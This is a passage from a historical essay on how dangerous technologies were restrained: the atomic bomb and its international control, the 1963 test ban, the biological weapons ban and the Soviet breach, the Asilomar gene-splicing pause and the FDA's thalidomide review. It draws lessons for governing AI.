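He did so after the United States entered the war. The Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb, was then little more than theory. It had 125,310 workers at its peak in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Nearly one in five workers on the large construction sites left or lost their jobs each month, so the total number who took part was much higher. Wellerstein estimates that building the bomb by August 1945 took about half a million people, or one American in 250.

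The bomb project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1% of what the United States spent on the war. Almost two-thirds of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one. The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, were a tiny part of the workforce. No company would have paid for Oak Ridge without a customer, and no university could have afforded it. Szilard's letter may have made the American project start sooner, but the British were already working on a bomb, and the Germans and Soviets had begun research. Even if Szilard had stayed silent, at least one of these countries would very likely have pursued it.

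State control also meant that very few people knew enough to object. Harry Truman, the vice president, got his first full briefing only after Roosevelt's death had made him president. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, briefed him on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he took office. Less than four months later, Truman had used two of the project's bombs.

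### Why the scientists' objections failed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. He resigned late in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt, and he is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. In the essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why colleagues who shared his doubts had stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to debate its use only after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others feared for their careers. His departure did not delay the project, because it no longer depended on any one physicist.

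The scientists who stayed could give advice, but few could give it directly to the officials considering how to use the bomb. Stimson's Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientific administrators, met on 31 May 1945 with four physicists as advisers, among them Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Over lunch they discussed showing Japan what the bomb could do before using it on a city. They rejected the idea because the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners to the site, and the weapon would lose its shock value. The committee recommended bombing a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, without warning.

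A committee at the project's Chicago laboratory disagreed. Led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, it wanted the government in June to show the bomb's power in an empty area before using it on Japan. The Franck Report warned that attacking a city without such a display would certainly set off an arms race, which only international control could then stop. But Oppenheimer and the other three advisers replied that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on 21 June the Interim Committee sided with them. One Interim Committee member, the navy official Ralph Bard, changed his mind a few days later and asked for a warning to Japan, but the plan did not change.

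Szilard then tried to reach Truman directly. His petition of 17 July, which 70 Chicago scientists signed, asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibility. The petition went through official channels to Groves, who held on to it until August. There is no sign that Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. By Gosling's figures, the two bombs had killed about 210,000 people by January 1946.

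The scientists failed partly because they disagreed among themselves. When the head of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its staff in July, 69 favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, a phrase vague enough to include bombing a city. Another 23 wanted the bomb used in whatever way was most effective militarily. Truman had expert support for either decision. The objectors also had nothing left to withhold, because the army owned the uranium and the plants, and the designs were finished. Secrecy laws kept them from appealing to voters or Congress.

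Stimson removed Kyoto from the list of targets because of its cultural importance, and Nagasaki took its place. His conscience probably saved many people in Kyoto while others died in Nagasaki, but he did not oppose using the bomb. Another president would probably have used it too. Truman had inherited a finished weapon and a plan, most of his advisers supported using it, and they feared that the alternative was an invasion with heavy casualties.

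### Civilian control and a state monopoly

After the war the scientists had more success, because the next decision was up to Congress. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945 would have given military officers a strong position on a new atomic commission and punished security violations with up to ten years in prison. Many scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge went to Washington to oppose it. They could now speak publicly and found senators willing to delay the bill. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill that put civilians in charge.

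Groves opposed McMahon's bill, mainly because he thought it gave the military too little control and secrets too little protection, but Congress passed it and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Act gave five full-time civilian commissioners control of the nuclear programme, including the weapons. It also created a state monopoly. The government owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that made it, and private companies worked on weapons only as its contractors. (Congress let companies own nuclear power stations from 1954.)

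This law was a binding rule of the strictest kind, and it worked within the United States. No American company has ever built a nuclear bomb for itself or sold one. But Congress had no power to bind the Soviet Union.

### What international ownership would have meant

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power agency, published a plan for the international control of atomic energy. Oppenheimer had largely shaped it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it the most detailed proposal of its time. Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspection alone could work. A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. The plan therefore proposed taking the dangerous work away from states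 altogether.

A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would supply countries with fuel that was supposed to be unusable in bombs, though such fuel later proved impossible to make. It would also inspect the power stations and laboratories that countries were still allowed to run. If inspectors found a government refining its own uranium, that would prove a violation, whatever reason the government gave. The authority would also do its own weapons research, so that its scientists could recognise any new danger.

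The planners assumed the system might break down, so they wanted to spread the authority's plants across several countries. That way, no state would gain too much if governments seized the plants on their soil. The planners wrote nothing about punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement was to rest on openness and cooperation, which meant it depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together.

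Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and rewrote important parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). His version, the Baruch Plan, left mining and refining to private companies under inspection and licence. It also provided for swift punishment of violations, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the veto that the Soviet Union could have used in the Security Council to block such punishment.

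Critics, including Acheson, thought the argument over the veto was pointless. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and they would not need a United Nations vote to do that. The order of the steps mattered more, because the Soviet Union would first have to accept a survey of its uranium and other resources, while the United States could go on making bombs until late in the process. Washington could therefore learn where the Soviet mines and plants were and then withdraw, having given up very little. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union was being asked to show its only two cards, its scientific progress and its uranium deposits, before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

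Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so it would have disarmed first and then had to trust Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. Neither government changed its position. On 31 December, ten members of the United Nations commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan was never adopted.

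### Why the Soviet Union refused

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan would have failed even without some of the causes of its failure. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. He did not want foreign inspectors in his country, and they might have given American bombers a list of targets. Soviet officials also expected the Americans and their allies to control any international authority. Many American officials were confident that their country could stay ahead for years, so they saw little reason to give up its best weapon.

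Goodwill would not have solved the problem of inspection. The Americans wanted inspections thorough enough to reveal a secret bomb programme, but these would have made the Soviet Union easier to attack, and Stalin would not have accepted them. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how personalities shaped events, citing Baruch's vanity and Truman's dislike of Oppenheimer, but they doubt that better negotiators would have succeeded. They name Stalin dying in 1945, instead of 1953, as one of the few changes that might have mattered. They warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side, so its motives are less certain.

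The Franck Report had predicted an arms race, and one followed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, well before most American planners expected it to. The number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. While only the United States had the bomb, some generals and writers proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build one. Truman did not attack, though Zaidi and Dafoe give much of the credit for this to a public tired of war and to officials who thought they had plenty of time.

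### The test ban of 1963

The first important limit on nuclear weapons came from a narrower agreement. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion, and one of them died. Scientists then found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth. The chemist Linus Pauling got more than 9,000 scientists to sign a petition against testing, and large protest groups formed in Britain, Japan and the United States. The Americans, British and Soviets stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed.

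In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and President John Kennedy came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Both men said afterwards that they wanted an agreement. They first tried to ban all nuclear tests, but underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, and the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, while Kennedy's negotiators wanted at least seven. In June 1963 Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, and on 5 August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from a distance, so no country had to admit inspectors.

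In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protest movement much of the credit for limits on nuclear testing. He argues that Eisenhower and Kennedy both wanted limits because they worried about public opinion at home and abroad. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped lead the American protest group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and urged Kennedy to make a speech about peace. Wittner also cites Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who said that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling had done the most to move the president towards a treaty.

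Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) gives the movement much less weight and treats the test ban as part of a wider settlement over Germany. Soviet leaders badly wanted to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and a test ban that West Germany joined would help. On this account, the treaty came from a bargain between governments about power in Europe, and both sides might have wanted it even without any protesters.

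The timing partly supports Trachtenberg. In August 1962, when the movement was already strong, the United States and Britain offered a ban without inspections, and the Soviet Union turned it down. Less than a year later Khrushchev accepted much the same idea. The main changes in between were the Cuban crisis and his worsening quarrel with China, which was working on its own bomb. But the protests help explain why the offer existed, and why it covered tests that spread fallout but not underground ones. After signing the treaty, the United States carried out more nuclear tests than it had before, all of them underground.

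Kennedy's role was probably less unusual than Khrushchev's. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, so another American president might well have accepted one in 1963. Kennedy had to win over the Senate, which approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 after he worked with Cousins to organise public support. Khrushchev had nobody comparable to persuade, and his change of mind made the agreement possible. This fits Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders matter most where they face the fewest institutional constraints. However, France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere for years.

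### What state control achieved

Supporters of a government takeover of AI can fairly point out that a state monopoly kept nuclear weapons out of private hands. The United States had no rival bomb companies that might cut precautions to please investors, and elected politicians could put civilians in charge of the weapons. But states continued to compete with each other, and they had armies and much larger budgets than companies. In the race model's terms, the Atomic Energy Act merged the teams inside one country but did not change the lead or the enmity between countries. The 1963 treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because each side could verify the other's compliance without exposing itself, and because both could keep their weapons.

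Nationalising a dangerous technology also changes who can object. Scientists had more influence in 1946, when Congress debated a bill in public, than in 1945, when a few officials controlled both the project and the news about it. A secret AI project might leave its researchers in the same position as Szilard, whose petition had to pass through the general he was trying to overrule.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

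*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works point to several differences that make nuclear institutions hard to copy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure and guard, but AI is software, which is much harder to monitor and changes faster than international bodies usually can. AI is also useful throughout the economy, so a ban on "dangerous" work would affect far more people than a ban on bomb plants. Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, but governments had not reached similar agreement about the risks of AI.

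Zaidi and Dafoe also say that an AI race could be harder to stop than the nuclear arms race. Once a country can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy, more warheads bring it little advantage, but they see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having.

Hatz nevertheless thinks the comparison is useful, partly because failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid. One lesson in the works she reviews is that rivals will reject a proposal that locks in one country's lead. Several of the researchers also suggest treating the advanced chips used to train AI as the equivalent of uranium, because few companies can make them and they are physical objects that can be counted. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling chips would do little about a model that already exists, because anyone who obtains its weights can copy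 them.

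## Germ weapons and gene splicing, 1969 to 1979

Germ weapons are harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because germs can be grown in a tank inside a building that passes for a vaccine factory, while bomb material requires scarce uranium and enormous plants. Even so, two attempts at restraint in biology began within five years of each other, each with a handful of people. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons, which use bacteria or viruses to spread disease. His decision led to a treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. In July 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments in gene splicing, the joining of DNA from different organisms. That pause held and grew into rules that other countries adopted.

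### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, came to the subject by accident in 1963, while he was a summer consultant to the government's new arms control agency. An officer showed him round Fort Detrick, the army's germ weapons centre in Maryland, where a seven-storey building with fake windows held equipment for making anthrax spores. Meselson recalls in *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave to Statecraft at 94, that he asked why the army wanted germ weapons and the officer replied that they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

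Meselson thought the best reason to get rid of germ weapons was that they were cheap. The United States was safer when the most destructive weapons were so expensive that hardly anyone else could afford them, and it had nothing to gain by showing poorer countries that a cheap substitute worked. A president who saw American interests clearly could accept this argument without any special conscience.

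Lyndon Johnson's security adviser was too busy to look into the matter. Meselson promoted a petition against biological warfare that more than 5,000 scientists signed, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012). After winning the 1968 election, Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, as his national security adviser. The two men met by chance at Boston airport, where Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing" and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson now remembers Kissinger as already a good friend. Meselson (1969) was more modest, writing that he would be glad if the *New York Times* were right that they were close friends and neighbours.

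Others were pushing the same way. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, uses declassified files to show that in April 1969 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a policy review because he expected growing public criticism. The Vietnam War had made Americans more hostile to such programmes. That summer a panel of the president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. Twenty-nine biologists, lawyers and disarmament experts met in July to discuss chemical and biological warfare, and Slater (1969), the president of the Salk Institute, reported on the meeting to Kissinger. The review would probably have reached much the same conclusion without Meselson, although his papers gave Kissinger an expert case he could use.

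The armed forces also had doubts about germ weapons. A commander needs to know how many aircraft to send, but the effect of a germ weapon depends on the wind, the weather and the dose that makes a person ill. The army had measured that dose for tularaemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, who objected to killing, and then curing them with antibiotics. Meselson says the services still showed little interest in buying germ weapons. However, *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a programme that had finally succeeded after 25 years, just when Nixon ended it. Both accounts could be largely right, since a weapon can work in trials and still add little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads. When Nixon's speechwriter William Safire asked about keeping a few germs as a deterrent, Nixon answered, "If somebody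 uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," according to Safire's memoir *Before the Fall* (1975).

Nixon (1969) publicly warned in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that germ warfare could have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and said he hoped other nations would follow the American example. He also wanted credit as a peacemaker during an unpopular war. Wampler found that the day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Johnson could not have achieved this, which Nixon thought would give "our house liberals something to think about".

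The classified order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), limited the programme to defensive research. It allowed scientists to study the offensive uses of germs only as far as defence required, and it kept chemical weapons for retaliation. It did not cover toxins, which are poisons that living things make and chemists can sometimes copy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep toxins, and the State Department wanted to give them up. Kissinger suggested banning only those that came from living organisms. Meselson wrote him a paper that borrowed a line from a *Washington Post* editorial, asking how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon banned military toxins however they were made. By Meselson's account, Kissinger later told him that only the passage about the president's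 credibility had mattered. If his memory is right, Meselson had his clearest personal effect on this decision, and he had it by arguing that Nixon's reputation was at stake.

The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. But despite the president's order, the Central Intelligence Agency kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Congress discovered this only in 1975.

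### A treaty without inspectors

In 1969 Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which were a harder problem. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in kinds or amounts that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The British draft had also banned research, but the two superpowers dropped that ban, as Leitenberg notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

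Whether the convention bans a piece of work therefore depends on its purpose, and the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. The convention provided for no inspections to check which one a country was making. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials accepted this because the United States did not rely on germ weapons and would still have its nuclear arsenal if the Soviet Union cheated.

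Meselson defends even an unverified treaty with an argument he heard from a Soviet negotiator. When officials meet to consider a secret weapons programme, someone from the foreign ministry may ask what will happen if other countries find out. A treaty strengthens that objection, because a leader caught lying to other leaders finds it harder to negotiate with them afterwards. This did not discourage the Soviet leaders. It may have discouraged some other governments, though nobody can count the programmes that never began.

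### What the Soviet Union did instead

The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since 1928. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, when the treaty was nearly ready to sign. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of which nominally belonged to a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Several plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if war seemed likely.

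The idea came partly from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who wanted money for biology and advised the Politburo, the party's highest body. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind because, until 1964, Soviet leaders backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the modern science of heredity, and Ovchinnikov saw that gene splicing would widen the gap. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, several of whom said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research. They thought he used it to gain power and to fund the scientists he favoured. Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas warns that the remark may be apocryphal.

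His main military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some Soviet officers, like Nixon, thought germ weapons were pointless for a country with nuclear missiles. In Washington, several departments and outside scientists reviewed that argument while newspapers and senators watched. In Moscow, few people knew about the programme, and the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left military questions largely to the generals, so the doubters had nowhere to take their case.

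Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon. When the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former weapons buildings at Fort Detrick in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that American work was continuing in secret. The FBI and the US army had encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false information through a double agent. After November 1969, some of it suggested that the United States still had a hidden germ weapons programme. Senior officials learned of the deception in 1971 and stopped it. A summary from the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the deception may have strengthened a belief the Soviets already held. Leitenberg found no mention of it in the later Central Committee papers, so its effect is uncertain.

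Soviet spies never found the supposed American programme, so distrust alone doesn't explain the scale of the Soviet one. Zilinskas gives more weight to the generals' habit of copying any new Western technology and to the chance of keeping this one secret. An enemy who did not know about an altered germ could not prepare a vaccine against it. Signing the treaty helped keep the secret by making other countries less suspicious.

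### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. At least 68 died over about two months. Maintenance workers at a military plant called Compound 19 had failed to replace a filter in a vent, and spores had drifted out over the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

American intelligence agencies soon suspected the plant, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) recount in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*. They knew of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around it. But they believed that inhaled anthrax kills within days, so they wrongly attributed the later deaths to infected meat. The CIA asked Meselson to examine the evidence, and he found no sign of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat should cause. This made him distrust the agencies' sources. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present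 the meat story in the United States, and a year later he told the Senate that the evidence supported the story.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled spores. Nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died further along the same line. Forgotten research from the 1950s had shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, which explained the timing. Meselson and six colleagues set out the findings in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which concluded that the military facility was responsible.

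One of the best-informed supporters of the ban had doubted for a decade that this outbreak revealed a breach. He was honest and careful, but he could not examine the evidence while the Soviet Union kept foreigners out of the city, and he changed his mind when he could. After the accident, the Soviet military had moved anthrax production to a plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, with an estimated capacity of 300 tons in 220 days.

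Inspection might not have caught all this, but it would have made hiding it much harder. Negotiators spent years on an inspection agreement. The United States rejected it in 2001, saying that it doubted the agreement would work and that inspections would put defensive research and business secrets at risk. Meselson blames the drug makers' trade association for assuming that companies would object to visits. He says the head of Merck told him, too late, that Merck would have welcomed them.

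### A pause among biologists

In 1971 Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg was annoyed at first, but he could not rule out such an infection, so he postponed the experiment.

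Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly simple way to get bacteria to take up and copy spliced DNA, one that many laboratories would soon be able to use. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues, including Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that pays for most American medical research, to prepare safety rules.

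No law backed the request, but no laboratory in open science is known to have broken the pause. The scientists who made the request led the field and were postponing experiments they wanted to do. They also promised an international meeting within months, so nobody had to wait indefinitely. Britain's Medical Research Council told the scientists it funded to comply. If Berg had kept quiet, someone else would probably have raised the alarm, since Pollack and the 1973 conference already had, but a request from people with no such experiments to postpone might have been easier to ignore.

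### Matching precautions to the risk

About 140 people, nearly all of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Some wanted the restrictions lifted at once, including Watson, who had signed the letter. Nobody had measured the danger, so the debate was partly about how to act on a guess. Lawyers who spoke on the last evening warned that an accident could expose the scientists and their universities to ruinous lawsuits, and several participants later said this focused their thinking.

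The meeting replaced the pause with a system in which organisers sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk, each with matching precautions. AI companies later borrowed this idea for some of their safety pledges. Splicing DNA between bacteria that already exchanged genes in nature needed little more than ordinary good practice. Work with animal viruses needed stricter laboratories, where air flowed inwards to stop germs drifting out. The participants agreed that some experiments, such as splicing genes from very dangerous germs, should not go ahead.

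Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, championed a second kind of barrier, bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then bred a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients not found in the human gut. This gave biologists a reason to invest in safety, because a safer organism let them do experiments that the rules would otherwise forbid or confine to a few special laboratories.

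In June 1976 the NIH turned the scale into detailed guidelines, with four levels of laboratory and three levels of weakened organism. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar proposals in several respects. A university that ignored them could lose its federal grants, although they were not law, and other government agencies adopted them too. In less than two years, a voluntary pause had become close to a binding rule for academic scientists. Britain and other European countries drew up their own systems.

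Privately funded work was a gap in the rules because companies did not need NIH grants, though most said they would follow the guidelines anyway. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), a history of the race to make human insulin in bacteria, describes how the rules affected the competing teams. A Harvard team wanted to use human DNA, which required the highest containment, so in 1978 it flew to a laboratory at Porton Down, Britain's former germ warfare centre, where the attempt failed. The new company Genentech and its academic partners won the race that year with genes built from chemicals, which did not fall under the same restrictions.

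Academic scientists were tempted as well. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had misunderstood the carrier's status, destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The episode became public months later, and senators questioned the researchers about it.

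### Cambridge and Congress

Harvard's plans for a higher-containment laboratory alarmed some of its own scientists, who took their objections to the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting with the university, held a packed public hearing in June 1976. The city council then asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended, and appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the question. After hearing both sides for months, the board decided unanimously that the work could go ahead with more safeguards than the NIH required. The council made the board's recommendations law in February 1977.

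The residents understood a technical dispute and reached a moderate decision, which many scientists had not expected. Unlike the NIH guidelines, their ordinance also covered private laboratories.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to extend the rules to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent national commission, while Representative Paul Rogers preferred to leave the job to the health department. Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission, and many wanted a federal law only if it would override stricter local rules. New evidence helped them. Specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and Cohen reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA by themselves. Kennedy dropped his bill that autumn, and none of the others became law. The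 NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, as further tests suggested the original fears had been too great.

The gene-splicing pause is therefore good evidence that competitive people can wait for one another, but it doesn't show that their waiting prevented a disaster. They also gave up relatively little by waiting. If the hazards had been worse, or the pause had lasted ten years, many more laboratories would have had a reason to break it.

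### Why one restraint spread

The number of participants explains less about these outcomes than one might expect. Many laboratories could soon splice genes, while the germ weapons treaty depended mainly on two superpowers, yet it was the treaty that failed. A single determined cheat was enough, as it had been when the French physicists published in 1939.

American biologists depended on an agency that could cut off their grants if they broke the rules, whereas Ovchinnikov worked in a Soviet system where proposing a forbidden weapon was the best way to get a grant. Nixon could not change that by example, and he had no power over the Soviet budget.

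Biologists also had less to gain than armies from cheating in secret. A biologist's career depends on publishing results, and publishing a forbidden experiment would reveal the breach, whereas a secret weapon is worth more when nobody knows it exists. Commercial work lies between the two, since a company can keep its methods secret but eventually has to sell a product. A biologist could therefore trust a promise from a rival laboratory that a general could not safely have trusted from a rival army.

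Nixon thought germ weapons added little to American security and was willing to give them up alone, so he did not need to trust the Soviet Union. This made his decision easy but a weak example, since Soviet generals who wanted the weapons had no reason to copy him. The treaty may still have helped stop germ weapons from becoming normal. Few countries are known to have built them since, though Iraq did in the 1980s.

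### Whether the public had a say

Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The historian Susan Wright developed this criticism in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that when biologists treated gene splicing as a problem of laboratory accidents, they made it a question that only they could answer. The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building Biopreparat.

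Berg defended the narrow agenda in the essay *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008). The participants had a few days to settle an urgent safety question, and he doubted that they could have agreed if they had also discussed ethics and politics. Journalists sat through the sessions and reported the arguments afterwards, and he thought this openness had helped to win public trust.

His reply is convincing about the four days at Asilomar, when the meeting could easily have settled nothing. It is less convincing about the next two years, when scientists had time to bring others in and often resisted doing so. The Cambridge board showed that they had less to fear from the public than they thought. Berg himself doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar for newer disputes, where people disagree about values as well as hazards. He advised researchers at public institutions to work out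 rules with the public early, before company scientists came to dominate a field.

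## The American refusal to license thalidomide

The gene-splicing rules of the 1970s barely applied to private companies, but American drug law had bound them since 1938, when Congress made it illegal to sell a new medicine without first sending the government evidence of its safety. In 1960 and 1961, a newly hired official used this law to keep thalidomide, a sedative that damages unborn children, off the American market.

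### The deaths behind the 1938 law

By 1937 patients had been safely taking sulfanilamide for streptococcal infections as tablets and powder. That year the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a chemical used in antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments. More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, as Ballentine (1981) notes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*.

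It was legal to sell an untested drug, even a poisonous one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because its label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol and it did not. Nearly all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and those six had caused all the deaths. Watkins killed himself. The firm's owner said he felt no responsibility, because there had been no error in manufacturing.

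A bill to replace the drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by David Cavers, a lawyer who helped draft the bill, describes the fight over it. Newspapers and magazines hardly mentioned the bill because they feared losing advertising income, and almost every member of Congress had an affected business in his district. Cavers seldom doubted that some law would pass. But the drafters had kept the FDA in its old role of catching offenders after the fact, and he thought a full licensing system was politically impossible and perhaps beyond the science of the time. The section on new drugs came after the Elixir deaths, so the disaster changed the law's contents as well as speeding its passage.

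Under the act that the U.S. Congress (1938) passed that June, a company could start selling a new drug on the sixtieth day after applying, unless the government objected. Officials could extend the period to 180 days if they needed longer to investigate. The company had to supply proof that the drug was safe, and an examiner did not have to show that it was harmful. The government could refuse a drug because the tests did not show that it was safe, or because officials had too little information to tell.

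### Kelsey's review

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. She was the newest of about a dozen medical officers, several of whom worked half-time. A month later her supervisors gave her the thalidomide application from Merrell, a company in Cincinnati, because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. Europeans had been taking the drug since 1957.

In an oral history for the FDA, Kelsey recalled that all three reviewers found problems. The chemist, Lee Geismar, had open questions about the chemistry and, having trained in Germany, noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of German documents. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals could swallow huge doses unharmed, but they absorbed very little, so this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Kelsey herself thought the medical claims were "too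 glowing" for the evidence. Most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were more like testimonials than scientific studies.

The reviewers told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it with more material, the reviewers had another sixty days to find and explain any remaining faults. On the fifty-ninth day, someone at the agency checked that a letter had gone out.

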